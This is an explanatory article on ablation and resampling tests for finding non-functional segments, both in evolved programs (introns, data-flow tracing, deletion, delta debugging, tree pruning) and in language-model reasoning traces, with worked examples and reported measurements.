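# Ablation and resampling tests for non-functional segments in evolved programs and reasoning traces

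## What does it mean for a segment to do nothing?

Ablation means removing part of a system and measuring how the output changes. If the output stays the same, the part looks idle. Researchers have tried this on computer programs produced by evolutionary search and on the reasoning a language model writes before it answers a question, both of which seem to contain a good deal of idle material. Language models can also be tested by resampling, in which the experimenter removes part of the reasoning and has the model write the rest again.

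A segment is the unit that a test removes or alters, such as an instruction in a program or a sentence or step in a reasoning trace. A segment is idle under a given test if removing or altering it in that way does not change the output. The test must be stated because the same segment can be idle under one test and indispensable under another.

### Evolved programs

Genetic programming is a method of machine learning that breeds computer programs by variation and selection. In linear genetic programming each program is a list of instructions that run from top to bottom. The instructions work on registers, memory cells that each hold one number. An instruction reads one or two registers (or a register and a constant), performs an operation such as addition, and writes the result into a register, overwriting what stood there before. The inputs are in certain registers at the start. One register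 serves as the output register, and the number in it when the last instruction has run is the program's output. A very small program of this kind, with input register x and output register y, might read:

```
a := 12 * x
b := a + 6
y := b
```

With 7 in x, the first line puts 84 in a, the second puts 90 in b, and the third copies the 90 to y.

*On Linear Genetic Programming* (Brameier, 2004) describes how a search finds such programs. It starts with a population of random programs and a set of fitness cases, each an input and its desired output. For the function above, they might be 1 with 18, 2 with 30 and 7 with 90. The algorithm runs a program on every fitness case and scores it by its error, such as the average squared difference between actual and desired outputs. It then draws two small groups of programs at random and picks the program with the smallest error from each. Copies of these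 two winners replace two losers. The original winners then exchange runs of instructions, or a random change replaces an operation, a register or a constant. The cycle repeats for many generations.

In an evolved program, an intron is an instruction, or group of instructions, whose removal does not change the program's output. Brameier takes the term from biology, where it refers to stretches of DNA that a cell does not translate into protein. Selection depends only on the score, which introns do not affect, so they pass to the next generation along with the rest of the program. Finding them is useful because a program has to run once for every fitness case, and introns take time on each run.

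### Reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reasoning models write a long passage, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Since each token depends on all earlier ones, the answer can depend on anything in the trace. For the question "What is 12 times 7, plus 6?", a short trace would be "12 times 7 is 84. Adding 6 gives 90. The answer is 90."

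Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same question can produce a different trace on every run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single trace is therefore not enough, and that a claim about what a sentence causes has to rest on many possible continuations. An ordinary evolved program always gives the same output for the same input, so one re-run per fitness case is enough, but for a trace "no change" is an estimate. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, for example, draw five answers from each shortened trace and require at least four to be right. A shortened trace that leads to the right answer only half the time would still pass this test about 19 per cent of the time.

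A trace also isn't already divided into parts the way a program is. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split the text at blank lines and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", then merge any piece shorter than twelve words into the previous one. On competition mathematics problems, traces then average 22 to 70 steps, depending on the model. Nikankin and colleagues split roughly by sentence. Both methods are defensible, but "half of the steps are idle" means something different under each.

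One reason to test traces is that every token takes computing time and energy. The other is that people read traces to learn how a model reached its answer, and a trace misleads them if the answer did not depend on the steps they read.

### Every input, or only the ones tested

Saying that a line of a program does nothing can mean that it doesn't change the output for any possible input, or only that it didn't change the output for the inputs tested. Brameier defines both. Under Definition 3.1, an instruction is effective at its position if it influences the output for at least one possible input. Otherwise it is noneffective, and hence an intron. The weaker Definition 3.2 counts an instruction as noneffective if it does not influence the output for the fitness cases.

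Suppose that the program above has acquired two more lines at its end:

```
if (x > 100)
    y := 0
```

The condition never holds for the fitness cases 1, 2 and 7, so the program gives the same outputs with or without these lines. They are idle under Definition 3.2. For an input of 200, the program returns 0 instead of 2406, so the lines are not introns under Definition 3.1. Deleting them would improve this program, but deleting such lines could as easily make another program worse. Brameier warns that removing code that was idle only on the fitness cases may change how a program behaves on new data.

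Running a program can establish the stronger claim only if there are few enough inputs to try them all. A program with three true-or-false inputs has eight possible input combinations, and if all eight are fitness cases, the two definitions coincide. A program that reads real numbers has too many possible inputs to try, so the stronger claim has to be argued from the code itself. This is easiest for a structural intron, an instruction whose result never flows into the output register. A semantic intron is harder to find because its result does flow towards the output, but the instruction changes nothing, as when a line multiplies by 1.

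Brameier's own deletion test is even weaker than Definition 3.2, because it compares only the program's score before and after the deletion, and two programs with different outputs can have the same total error.

This distinction works differently for traces because a trace has only one input, the question the model wrote it for. A sentence like "Adding 6 gives 90" would be out of place under most other questions. The run can still vary, and so can the model that reads the shortened text and supplies the answer. A finding that a sentence is idle therefore applies only to that sentence in that trace, with that reader model.

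### Alone, or together with others

Consider three lines, where x is either 0 or 1 and where u and v are both 0 when the program starts:

```
u := x
v := x
y := u or v
```

Suppose a program's first line sets u to x, its second sets v to x, and its last outputs "u or v", where x is 0 or 1 and both variables start at 0. The output equals x. Without the first line, the program computes "0 or x", which is still x. Without the second, it computes "x or 0", which is also x. Both lines are therefore idle under a leave-one-out test, which deletes one segment at a time and keeps all the others. But if both lines are deleted, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever x is 1.

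A result is overdetermined when two or more segments each suffice for it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Mueller (2024) explains this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

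Mueller studies neurons and other components inside neural networks, and acknowledges that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, each usually adds a measurable amount to it. Overdetermination seems more likely in written reasoning. A trace that calculates 84 and then checks the multiplication by another method contains the number twice, and the next step can use either one. Nikankin and colleagues cut each trace off at the earliest point where it suffices for the answer, partly to avoid analysing a text that contains several sufficient routes.

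In a related pattern called preemption, a second cause takes effect only when the first is missing. Something similar happens in reasoning traces when the model can regenerate the rest after a deletion. Macar and colleagues report that an idea they delete often reappears later.

Deleting one instruction at a time can also make non-functional code look necessary. If a program contains `y := y + 1` followed immediately by `y := y - 1`, the two lines together do nothing, but deleting either one shifts the output by 1. Brameier counts combinations of instructions as introns for this reason, and notes that his deletion test misses introns longer than one instruction.

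In principle, one could avoid both errors by deleting every possible set of segments. A program of n instructions has 2^n − 1 such sets, or seven for three instructions and more than a million for twenty. Nikankin and colleagues dismiss an exhaustive search of their traces as infeasible and instead remove steps one at a time from a ranked list, keeping each removal only if the answer stays the same. For networks, Mueller recommends supplementing the usual test, which switches a component off where it is on, by also switching it on where it is off. This takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. In the three-line program, one would delete both of the first two lines and then put one back. The output would return to x, which shows what that line contributes.

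### The output, or the process behind it

Brameier notes in a footnote that code that is redundant for a solution is not necessarily redundant for the evolutionary process that found it. Introns may absorb some of the damage when variation breaks up a program, and they allow the search to make changes that do not immediately affect the score. Testing whether introns really help requires an experiment on the search itself, because deleting instructions from the final program cannot settle the question.

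Zhai and colleagues make much the same distinction for traces. They separate the question "was this step generated in vain?" from whether the model still needs the step to reach the correct answer, and they state that their measure of redundancy addresses only the second question. The trace about 12 times 7 shows how the answers can differ. Once the trace includes "The answer is 90", a reader who only has to report the result doesn't need the first two sentences, but the model may have used them to get to 90.

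The last sentence is the reverse case. It is enough on its own to produce a correct answer, but it contributes nothing to working that answer out. Nikankin and colleagues call such a sentence a shortcut step, and they delete shortcut steps before looking for the important ones. Otherwise the smallest sufficient set of steps could be a single sentence that states the result.

### What the test computes again

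The effect of deleting a segment depends largely on what happens afterwards. Re-running a program recomputes everything downstream, so the change reaches the output through every line that depended on the deleted one. For example, if we delete the first line of the program for 12x + 6, with a initially 0, b becomes 6, and so does y.

Deleting a sentence from a trace usually has no such consequence. Without its first sentence, the example reads: "Adding 6 gives 90. The answer is 90." The model wrote both sentences when 84 was already in the trace, and they still contain the 90 that came from it. A model that has to answer from this text will almost certainly report 90. Its internal state will differ because it processes the remaining words again without the first sentence, but those words are unchanged. The equivalent edit to the program would be to delete the first line and then overwrite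 b with the 90 recorded on an earlier run.

Causal inference has terms for this difference. Mueller credits them to Robins and Greenland (1992) and to Pearl (2001), in the related form of direct and indirect effects. In a reasoning trace, the direct effect of a segment is the change in the answer when one removes the segment and keeps the later text unchanged. The total effect is the change when one removes the segment and the model regenerates everything after it.

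Both are comparisons of probabilities. Let q be the question and s₁ to sₙ the steps of the trace, and let P(A | text) be the probability that the model gives answer A when it has to answer straight after that text. The direct effect of step sᵢ on answer A is then

P(A | q, s₁ … sₙ) − P(A | q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ₊₁ … sₙ).

Measuring the total effect requires resampling, which means generating many rollouts from a chosen point in a trace and comparing their answers. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the trace through to its answer. One set of rollouts starts just after sᵢ. The other starts just before sᵢ and includes only rollouts in which the model writes something different in its place. The total effect is the difference between the two sets in how often the answer is A.

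Suppose, using invented figures, that the model answers 90 in all of 100 rollouts that begin after the sentence "12 times 7 is 84", and in 92 of 100 that begin without it. The other eight contain a multiplication error. The sentence's total effect on the chance of answering 90 is 8 percentage points. Its direct effect is zero, because the later sentences already contain the 90.

The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. If we remove the trace's final sentence, delete "Adding 6 gives 90", and force the model to answer immediately, it may well report 84, so the direct effect is large. If the model can keep writing, it will probably add the 6 anyway, and the total effect is small. A small total effect can therefore mean either that the sentence never mattered or that the model supplied its content again later. Macar and colleagues deal with this by resampling until the content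 stays out of the trace.

Neither quantity corresponds exactly to re-running a program after deleting an instruction. That deletion leaves the instructions below it unchanged and alters only the values passing through them, whereas a model that rewrites the rest of its trace may take an entirely different route. A percentage of idle instructions is therefore not directly comparable to a percentage of idle sentences, even when both come from deleting one segment at a time.

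The table below lists the six main tests. Truncation, which the examples above did not use, cuts a trace after a given step and forces an answer. All six test whether a segment affects the output. Resampling also gives some information about the process, because one can compare the new text with the old, but none of the six tests whether idle code helped an evolutionary search. The last column gives the strongest conclusion that an idle result supports.

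| Test | What it removes | What it recomputes | What a finding of "idle" can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing data flow (programs) | Nothing at first; it marks instructions whose results never reach the output register | Nothing | The marked instructions have no effect for any input, singly or together |
| Deletion and re-run (programs) | One instruction | All later values, on each fitness case | That instruction alone has no effect on the fitness cases |
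| Truncation (traces) | Every step after a given point | The answer only | The steps after the cut are jointly unnecessary for this answer |
| Leave-one-out (traces) | One step | The answer only | That step alone has no direct effect |
| Joint deletion (traces) | Several steps at once | The answer only | Those steps together have no direct effect |
| Resampling (traces) | One step and all the text after it | All later text and the answer | That step alone has no total effect large enough for the number of rollouts to reveal |

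## How are idle instructions found in an evolved program?

Two of the six tests, data-flow tracing and deletion with re-run, apply to evolved programs. Tracing is fast but finds only structural introns. Deletion also finds semantic introns, though the result can depend on which other lines are still in the program. Brameier gives an algorithm for each test.

### Tracing data flow

Algorithm 3.1 goes through the program from the last instruction to the first, keeping a set of registers whose contents can still affect the output.

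1. Put the output register in the set and start at the end of the program.
2. Move up to the next instruction that writes to a register in the set, and mark it. If there is none, stop.
3. Take that register out of the set, because the marked instruction overwrites whatever the register held before.
4. Add the registers that the marked instruction reads, and return to step 2.

Every instruction still unmarked at the end is a structural intron.

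Conditional instructions need an exception at step 3. If `y := 0` is directly under `if (x > 100)`, the assignment runs only when x is greater than 100, and otherwise y keeps its earlier value. The algorithm therefore marks the condition together with the assignment, adds x to the set, and leaves y in it. The two lines added earlier to the 12x + 6 program thus count as effective code, although they were idle on all three fitness cases.

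Brameier's Example 3.2 is a nine-line program with three registers, a, b and c, each holding 0 or 1. All three can hold inputs, and a also holds the output.

```
1   b := c and 1
2   c := not a
3   a := c or b
4   c := b and b
5   b := c or 1
6   a := b and c
7   c := a and b
8   b := a or c
9   a := b or c
```

The table follows the algorithm up through the program, starting with only a in the set.

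| Line | Writes to | Is that register in the set? | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a | Yes | b, c |
| 8 | b | Yes | a, c |
| 7 | c | Yes | a, b |
| 6 | a | Yes | b, c |
| 5 | b | Yes | c |
| 4 | c | Yes | b |
| 3 | a | No | b |
| 2 | c | No | b |
| 1 | b | Yes | c |

Lines 2 and 3 are structural introns. Line 3 writes to a, but line 6 overwrites a before any other line reads it. Line 2 writes to c, and only line 3 uses that value before line 4 overwrites it.

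The set ends with only c in it, so the inputs in a and b cannot influence the output. Together, the seven remaining lines only copy c into a. Line 1 copies c to b and line 4 copies it back. Line 5 sets b to 1 whatever c is, so line 6 puts "1 and c", which is c, into a. The last three lines combine this value with itself or with 1 and get c each time. Algorithm 3.1 can't detect this because it checks only which registers each instruction reads and writes, not what the instruction computes.

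Brameier also describes such a program as a graph in which each instruction is a node with links to the instructions that supply its operands. Following these links from the node that produces the output leads to all the effective code and none of the structural introns. Introns may read values from the effective code, but they never supply values to it.

A small change elsewhere in the program can alter these links. Brameier obtained Example 3.2 by mutating one register in a program whose sixth line was `a := a and c`. Algorithm 3.1 marks all nine lines of the original program as effective. Both versions output c for every input, so the mutation does not affect the score, but it changes which lines can be safely deleted. Deleting line 3 makes the original program output "a and c", while the mutated program still outputs c.

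The algorithm visits each instruction once, so its running time grows in proportion to the program's length, n. Brameier says it takes about as long as running the program on one fitness case. His system copies the marked instructions into a temporary program and scores that copy on all the cases. The full program stays in the population, where later variation can still use its introns.

If a share p of the instructions are structural introns, Brameier estimates that scoring becomes faster by a factor of

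1/(1 − p).

For the nine-line program, p is 2/9 and the factor is about 1.3. The factor is 2 if half the instructions are introns and 5 if four fifths are. The formula leaves out the time the trace takes, which matters only when there are few fitness cases. With 100 cases and p = 1/2, tracing and scoring together take about as long as 51 runs of the full program, instead of 100. With only two cases, there would be no gain.

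Algorithm 3.1 works only for programs without loops and without jumps over more than one instruction. In a loop, a later line can supply a value to an earlier line in the next iteration, and a single upward trace would miss that dependency. A longer jump makes several assignments conditional at once, but the exception at step 3 covers only the assignment directly after the condition.

Structural introns cannot occur with a single register, because every instruction in Brameier's system reads at least one register and so uses the previous instruction's result. Additional registers make it easier for a program to compute values it never uses.

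### Connected instructions that change nothing

Semantic introns depend on what the operations do. Brameier lists eight types, all of them idle for every possible input. In the table below, r0 is a register that still matters at that point in the program.

| Type | Example | What is idle |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral operation | `r0 := r0 * 1` | The line itself |
| Multiplication by zero | `r0 := r1 * 0` | Earlier lines that serve only to compute r1 |
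| Constant result | `r0 := r1 - r1` | Earlier lines that serve only to compute r1 |
| Operations that cancel | `r1 := r0 + 1`, then `r0 := r1 - 1` | Both lines together, if nothing uses r1 afterwards |
| Undefined operation | `r0 := r1 / 0` | Earlier lines that serve only to compute r1, if the system returns a fixed value for division by zero |
| Condition that is never true | `if (r1 > r1)`, then `r0 := r2 + 3` | Both lines, and earlier lines that only they use |
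| Condition that is always true | `if (r1 <= r1)`, then `r0 := r2 + 3` | The condition, and earlier lines that matter only when it is false |
| Repeated condition | `if (r1 > 1)` twice in a row | One of the two conditions |

In several of these cases, the example line does have an effect. `r0 := r1 * 0` sets r0 to zero, which may be what the program needs, but the value of r1 no longer matters, so the lines that computed it are idle. Similarly, line 5 of the nine-line program, `b := c or 1`, makes b true whatever the value of c.

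Brameier recommends making semantic introns harder to produce. One can leave 0 and 1 out of the available constants, forbid instructions that subtract a register from itself, and make division by zero return a very large number, which makes programs that rely on it score badly. Semantic introns can still appear, because a program without the constant 0 can calculate zero in several steps, for instance by adding 2 to a register's value and later subtracting both that value and the 2. Brameier expects these longer constructions to be rarer because variation breaks them more easily. He also argues that programs are under less pressure to develop semantic introns when they have plenty of structural ones.

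### Deleting an instruction and scoring again

Algorithm 3.2 looks for the semantic introns that remain. It first records the program's score on the fitness cases, then deletes the first instruction and scores the program again. It restores the instruction only if the score has changed. It then does the same for each later instruction in order. Unlike in a leave-one-out test, instructions that were not restored are still missing when the algorithm tests later ones.

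The seven effective lines of Example 3.2 show the difference. Suppose the task is to output c and the fitness cases are all eight combinations of the three inputs. The score is the number of wrong outputs, so the full program scores 0. The middle columns of the table give the program's output after each deletion, in terms of the original inputs.

| Line | Output if only this line is missing | Output when Algorithm 3.2 tries this line | Result of Algorithm 3.2 |
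|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | Kept |
| 4 | c | c | Deleted |
| 5 | c | c | Deleted |
| 6 | a | a | Kept |
| 7 | c | c | Deleted |
| 8 | always 1 | c | Deleted |
| 9 | c | c | Deleted |

Algorithm 3.2 reduces the program to two lines, `b := c and 1` and `a := b and c`. Under the leave-one-out test, lines 1, 6 and 8 look necessary. The two tests disagree only about line 8, which is necessary only because of line 5, an idle line. In the full program, line 5 sets b to 1, and line 8 overwrites this with a copy of c before line 9 reads b. Without line 8, line 9 computes "1 or c", which is always 1. But if line 5 is removed first, b still holds the copy of c from line 1, so removing line 8 changes nothing.

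Structural introns can mislead a leave-one-out test in the same way. Deleting line 4 changes nothing in the seven-line program, but deleting it alone from the full nine-line program makes the output "not a". Line 4 normally overwrites the "not a" that line 2 put into c, and without it that value passes through lines 6 to 9 to the output. Line 2 was a structural intron only as long as line 4 was there. It is therefore better to remove all structural introns before testing single deletions. Brameier recommends this order for a different reason, because Algorithm 3.1 finds structural introns with far less computation.

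The choice of fitness cases can lead to a worse error. Suppose b and c are equal in every case. When Algorithm 3.2 deletes line 1, the program outputs b instead of c, and the score stays at 0. The algorithm then deletes every line except line 6, `a := b and c`. This short program is perfect on the fitness cases, but it outputs 0 for b = 0 and c = 1, where the original program outputs 1.

Trying all eight inputs prevents this error, but comparing only total scores can cause another. Suppose the task is to compute "b and c" and the seven-line program is an imperfect attempt at it. The program outputs c, which is wrong for the two inputs with b = 0 and c = 1. Without line 1 it outputs b, which is wrong for the two inputs with b = 1 and c = 0. Both versions have two errors, so Algorithm 3.2 would delete line 1, even though this changes the output for half of all inputs. Comparing the outputs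 case by case would avoid this with almost no extra computation.

Deletion is much slower than tracing. Testing a program of n instructions on m fitness cases takes n trials, each executing up to n instructions per case, so the running time grows with m × n². A program of 200 instructions tested on 100 cases can require up to four million executed instructions. Brameier considers this too slow for every program during the search, but useful for the final program if someone wants to understand the solution or needs it to run quickly.

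### Why no practical method finds all idle code

Brameier suggests repeating Algorithm 3.2 for all groups of two instructions, then three, and so on up to n, to catch the longer introns it misses on a given set of fitness cases. A program of 100 instructions already has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

It can be very hard to tell whether even a single instruction has an effect for any possible input. Suppose a program calculates the value of a long formula made of "and", "or" and "not", stores it in r, and ends with the line `y := y or r`, where y is otherwise 0. This line has an effect only if some combination of inputs makes the formula true. Determining whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. With 20 inputs, one can try all of the roughly one million combinations, but with 100 inputs there are far too many to try.

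Brameier makes a related argument about shortening expressions. A formula that is never true has "false" as its shortest equivalent, so a fast way of finding shortest equivalents would also solve satisfiability. He concludes that the problem is NP-complete, but his argument shows only that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem must also belong to that class itself, and his argument does not show that this one does.

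If programs may contain loops without a fixed limit, no algorithm can correctly decide in all cases whether an instruction is idle. An instruction after such a loop has an effect only if the loop ends, and Turing's halting problem shows that no procedure can determine this for every program. Most of Brameier's programs have no loops, so they always finish. All their introns are detectable in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation.

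A program without any introns may still be longer than it needs to be. Brameier gives the example of `r0 := r0 + 1` written twice. Deleting either line or both changes the result, so neither is an intron, but the single line `r0 := r0 + 2` could replace them. Similarly, Algorithm 3.2 reduced the seven-line program to two lines, neither of which can be deleted, but `a := c and 1` could replace both. Deleting lines can't produce these replacements. They require symbolic simplification, which rewrites the program as an expression and applies the rules of algebra or logic to it.

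### Minimal against single deletions only

Software testers have a similar problem when a long input crashes a program and they want to cut it down to the part responsible. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents delta debugging, a method that does this automatically. An earlier version of the work, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, reports that printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and that the method reduced the page to the single line responsible.

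Zeller distinguishes several meanings of "minimal". An input is a global minimum if no smaller subset of the original input also causes the crash. Confirming this by testing alone requires trying essentially all 2^n subsets of an input with n parts. An input is a local minimum if none of its own subsets causes the crash, and the number of tests needed to check this is still exponential in the size of the reduced input. Delta debugging guarantees only the weakest property, 1-minimality, which means that removing any single part makes the crash disappear, though removing two or more at once might not.

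The method first splits the input in half and tests each half. If one of them still causes the crash, the method continues with that half. Otherwise it divides the input into four pieces and tests each piece alone, then the input without each piece. Whenever a smaller input still causes the crash, it replaces the old one. If none of these inputs causes the crash, the method divides the input into smaller pieces, until each contains a single part. It stops when it has tried removing each remaining part on its own and none of the resulting inputs causes the crash.

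One can apply the same procedure to an evolved program by testing whether the output is unchanged instead of whether the browser crashes. One advantage over Algorithm 3.2 is that it starts with large pieces, so it can remove some groups of instructions that together have no effect. Suppose that an eight-line program contains `y := y + 1` in line 3 and `y := y - 1` in line 4, and that all the other lines are needed. When the method divides the program into four pieces, lines 3 and 4 form one piece, so it can remove both. If the same two instructions were in lines 4 and 5, they would fall into different pieces at every stage, and both would stay. The result would still be 1-minimal, since deleting either line alone changes the output.

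The other advantage is that delta debugging tries the remaining parts again before it stops, while Algorithm 3.2 makes one pass and does not return to instructions it has kept. Consider these two lines, where y already holds the right answer and t is 0:

```
t := y
y := t
```

Algorithm 3.2 keeps the first line because deleting it sets y to 0, and removes the second because deleting it doesn't change y. But now nothing reads t, so the first line has become a structural intron, which the finished pass leaves in place. Repeating the pass until no more lines can be removed would give a 1-minimal program. Running Algorithm 3.1 again would also remove this particular intron.

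The order of deletion also matters. A single pass over the nine-line program from bottom to top leaves lines 1, 4 and 6. Line 4 cannot be deleted when the pass reaches it because line 2 is still there, but it could be deleted once line 2 is gone.

MacIver (2019) explains in a blog post why developers accept such results. When a reducer can only run tests on an input, finding the true minimum almost always requires an exponential search. Practically all reducers therefore keep simplifying the example they start with until no available change works. Greedy deletion of steps from reasoning traces has the same limitation.

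### Random deletion in Push programs

Later researchers have extended deletion to other kinds of evolved programs, such as those written in Push, a language designed for genetic programming. Push instructions take their arguments from stacks, one for each type of data, and put their results back on a stack. For example, `3 4 integer_add` places two numbers on the integer stack and replaces them with 7. If the stacks don't hold the arguments an instruction needs, the instruction does nothing and the program continues. Any sequence of instructions is therefore a valid program, so one can delete any part and still run the rest.

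Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, use this property to shorten programs by random deletion. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, compare five versions of this method. Each version makes a small random change, usually a deletion, runs the program on all the training cases, and keeps the change only if the error on every case stays the same. It repeats this 10,000 times. Comparing the errors case by case prevents the mistake described above, in which a new error on one input offsets a corrected error on another.

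The simplest version removes one or two random pieces of the program, or sometimes a pair of parentheses. The other four work on the program's genome, a linear list of genes that the system translates into the program. They silence genes, which leaves them out of the translation. The basic genome method silences one to four genes at a time. Silencing several at once can remove instructions that cancel each other out. If a program has 50 genes and the only removable ones are a cancelling pair, the basic method has roughly a nine in ten chance of silencing exactly that pair within 10,000 steps. With 200 genes, the chance falls to about one in seven.

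Two versions can also restore a silenced gene while they silence others. An early deletion may have made another piece necessary, and restoring the gene lets the search undo this. For example, deleting line 1 of a program might make a later repair indispensable. Two versions can replace an instruction with one that has no effect. This helps with Push programs that count the instructions still waiting to run and use the count as a number, because an instruction's presence matters there even when its content doesn't. Deleting such an instruction would make it look necessary, whereas replacing it shows that its content is idle.

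Helmuth and colleagues tried the five methods on about 900 programs that earlier runs had evolved for 24 introductory programming tasks. All the programs gave correct results on the training cases. The researchers simplified each program 100 times with each method, since random deletion can produce a different result each time. On most tasks the average size fell by at least half. The versions that could restore genes produced somewhat smaller programs than the corresponding versions that could not, but the differences between methods were small compared with the overall reduction.

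They also ran the programs on test cases that neither evolution nor simplification had used. The share of programs that passed all of these cases rose from 65 per cent before simplification to 76 per cent afterwards. About 34 per cent of the programs that had failed passed once simplified, while about 1.3 per cent of those that had passed now failed.

These figures show how often code that is idle on the training cases is not idle for all inputs. In about 57,500 of some 449,400 simplifications, or 13 per cent, simplifying the program changed whether it passed the test cases. Removing code that has no effect on any input cannot do this, so each of those simplifications had removed or altered code that affects the output for other inputs. The true share is probably higher, because a program can change its output on unseen inputs and still fail.

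Most of these changes were improvements. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that large programs often contain pieces fitted to particular training cases, and they found that programs that became small were more likely to pass. But results varied widely between programs. On the Double Letters task, five of the six evolved programs kept working after simplification, while the sixth passed the test cases after only 37 of its 100 simplifications with the simplest method. Anyone who simplifies a single program should therefore check it on new data, even though the risk across all programs is low.

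### Replacing parts of a tree

In the oldest common form of genetic programming, a program is a tree, such as (x + 3) × (x − x), with the final operation at the top and variables and constants at the ends of the branches. Brameier points out that trees have no structural introns, because every part is connected to the top. All idle code in a tree is therefore semantic. Deleting part of a tree would leave the operation above it without an argument, so something has to take its place.

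Rockett (2020), in *Pruning of genetic programming trees using permutation tests*, replaces a subtree with a constant, the average of its output over the data. If the tree then performs no worse, the variation in the subtree's output contributed nothing. Earlier methods of this kind accepted a replacement if it changed the output by less than a user-chosen threshold. Rockett wanted to avoid choosing such thresholds and to account for code whose effect is too small to matter, such as adding 10⁻³² to a number close to 1.

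He uses a statistical test instead. He runs the original and the pruned tree on 20 validation records not used in training and calculates the squared error for each record. He takes the difference between the two groups of 20 errors, then mixes all 40 together, divides them at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the difference again. He repeats the random division 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. He keeps the subtree if the pruned tree's errors are larger than the original's by an amount that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, he replaces it with the constant. Because he tests many subtrees of the same tree, he also adjusts the results for the number of tests.

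Each pruned tree is compared with the original tree, not with the previous pruned version. This gives the test a chance to detect a large loss that builds up over a series of slightly harmful prunings.

The drawback is that "no significant difference" counts as a reason to prune. With 20 records, the test may miss real damage, especially if the errors vary widely between records. Rockett recognises that wrongly accepting a pruning is the more serious mistake, since wrongly rejecting one only leaves the tree larger than necessary. A 5 per cent significance level directly limits only the risk of wrongly rejecting a pruning.

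This weakness affected few of Rockett's results. He evolved trees for ten mathematical functions of one variable, with 1,000 runs for each setting, and pruning reduced the median tree size by about 20 per cent. He infers that in more than 95 per cent of the accepted prunings the tree's outputs were exactly the same before and after, so the result did not depend on the sensitivity of the test. He had expected many of the removed subtrees to have small effects. The share was much lower for one difficult function, falling to 52 per cent for the larger subtrees in the smallest trees. Identical outputs on 20 records also do not prove that a subtree is idle for all inputs.

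The median pruned subtree had only three nodes. For one function that he examines in detail, 66 to 91 per cent of the three-node prunings, depending on the size limit, replaced an operation on two constants, such as 0.3 + 0.4, with a single number. The program needs the result, 0.7, so the operation can be replaced but not removed. It is therefore not idle in Brameier's sense, and Algorithm 3.2 would have kept it. Expressions of the form x − x made up another 3 to 16 per cent.

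Rockett tested the pruned trees on 1,000 new records for each function. For at least 58 per cent of them, the error on these records did not change. When he had trained the trees on only 20 records, pruning usually made no significant difference to the error, though for some functions it made the largest trees worse. When he trained them on 100 records, pruning tended to reduce the error, and many of the reductions were statistically significant. He attributes this to the quality of the original trees. The test compares a pruned tree only with the tree it came from, so if evolution has produced a poor approximation, pruning finds a shorter version of it.

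## How much evolved code is idle, and does it help the search?

Idle code can make up from less than a tenth to more than nine tenths of an evolved program, depending on how the search is set up. Brameier measured the share in linear programs by tracing data flow, so his figures include only structural introns. What he calls "effective code" still contains semantic introns.

Most of his measurements come from two problems. In the surface problem, a program has to reproduce a hat-shaped surface from 400 points. In the spiral problem, it has to assign each of 194 points to one of two interlaced spirals. A run had 1,000 programs and lasted 1,000 generations. Programs started with 5 to 15 instructions and could not exceed 200.

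The table compares four ways of varying programs. Crossover exchanges runs of instructions between two programs. Segment mutation replaces a run with random instructions. Instruction mutation inserts or deletes a single instruction. In the last row, each insertion or deletion had to alter the effective code. In every row, a quarter of the variations changed only a register, an operation or a constant. Lengths are averages over all programs created in 100 runs.

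| Variation | Surface: length | Surface: effective | Surface: introns | Spiral: length | Spiral: effective | Spiral: introns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 180 | 67 | 63% | 185 | 102 | 45% |
| Segment mutation | 72 | 28 | 61% | 121 | 61 | 50% |
| Instruction mutation | 72 | 41 | 42% | 75 | 44 | 40% |
| Instruction mutation, effective code only | 39 | 27 | 30% | 55 | 50 | 9% |

Programs evolved with crossover contained about 113 structural introns on the surface problem, compared with about 31 for those evolved with instruction mutation. When Brameier raised the proportion of crossover from 10 to 100 per cent of all variations, the intron share rose from 55 to 74 per cent on the surface problem and from 38 to 47 per cent on the spiral problem.

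### Why the settings matter so much

Under crossover, programs soon grow close to the maximum length, so the share of introns depends on that maximum. On the surface problem, introns made up 38 per cent of the code with a limit of 25 instructions and 81 per cent with a limit of 1,000. On the spiral problem, the share rose from 22 per cent with a limit of 20 to 54 per cent with a limit of 1,000. Once programs can't get any longer, their effective code can still grow by replacing introns.

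The number of registers has an even larger effect. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), a theoretical study of linear genetic programming, contains a simple count that helps to explain it. After the last effective instruction, only the output registers still matter. If there are γ registers in total and γ_out of them are output registers, the share of all possible instructions that would be introns at that point is

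(γ − γ_out)/γ.

With six registers and one output, five out of six possible instructions would be introns, rising to 129 out of 130 with 130 registers.

Further up the program, later instructions may still need several registers. In Brameier's spiral programs with six registers, an average of 4.4 registers mattered at any position. With 130 registers, the average was 4.7. An instruction that wrote to a random register therefore had about a 73 per cent chance of hitting one that mattered with six registers, and less than a 4 per cent chance with 130. Structural introns made up 48 per cent of the code with six registers and 94 per cent with 130. The programs with 130 registers averaged eight effective instructions and misclassified far more points.

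These runs used unrestricted instruction mutation. When Brameier's system instead gave each new instruction a register that mattered, introns made up only 30 per cent of the code, even with 130 registers.

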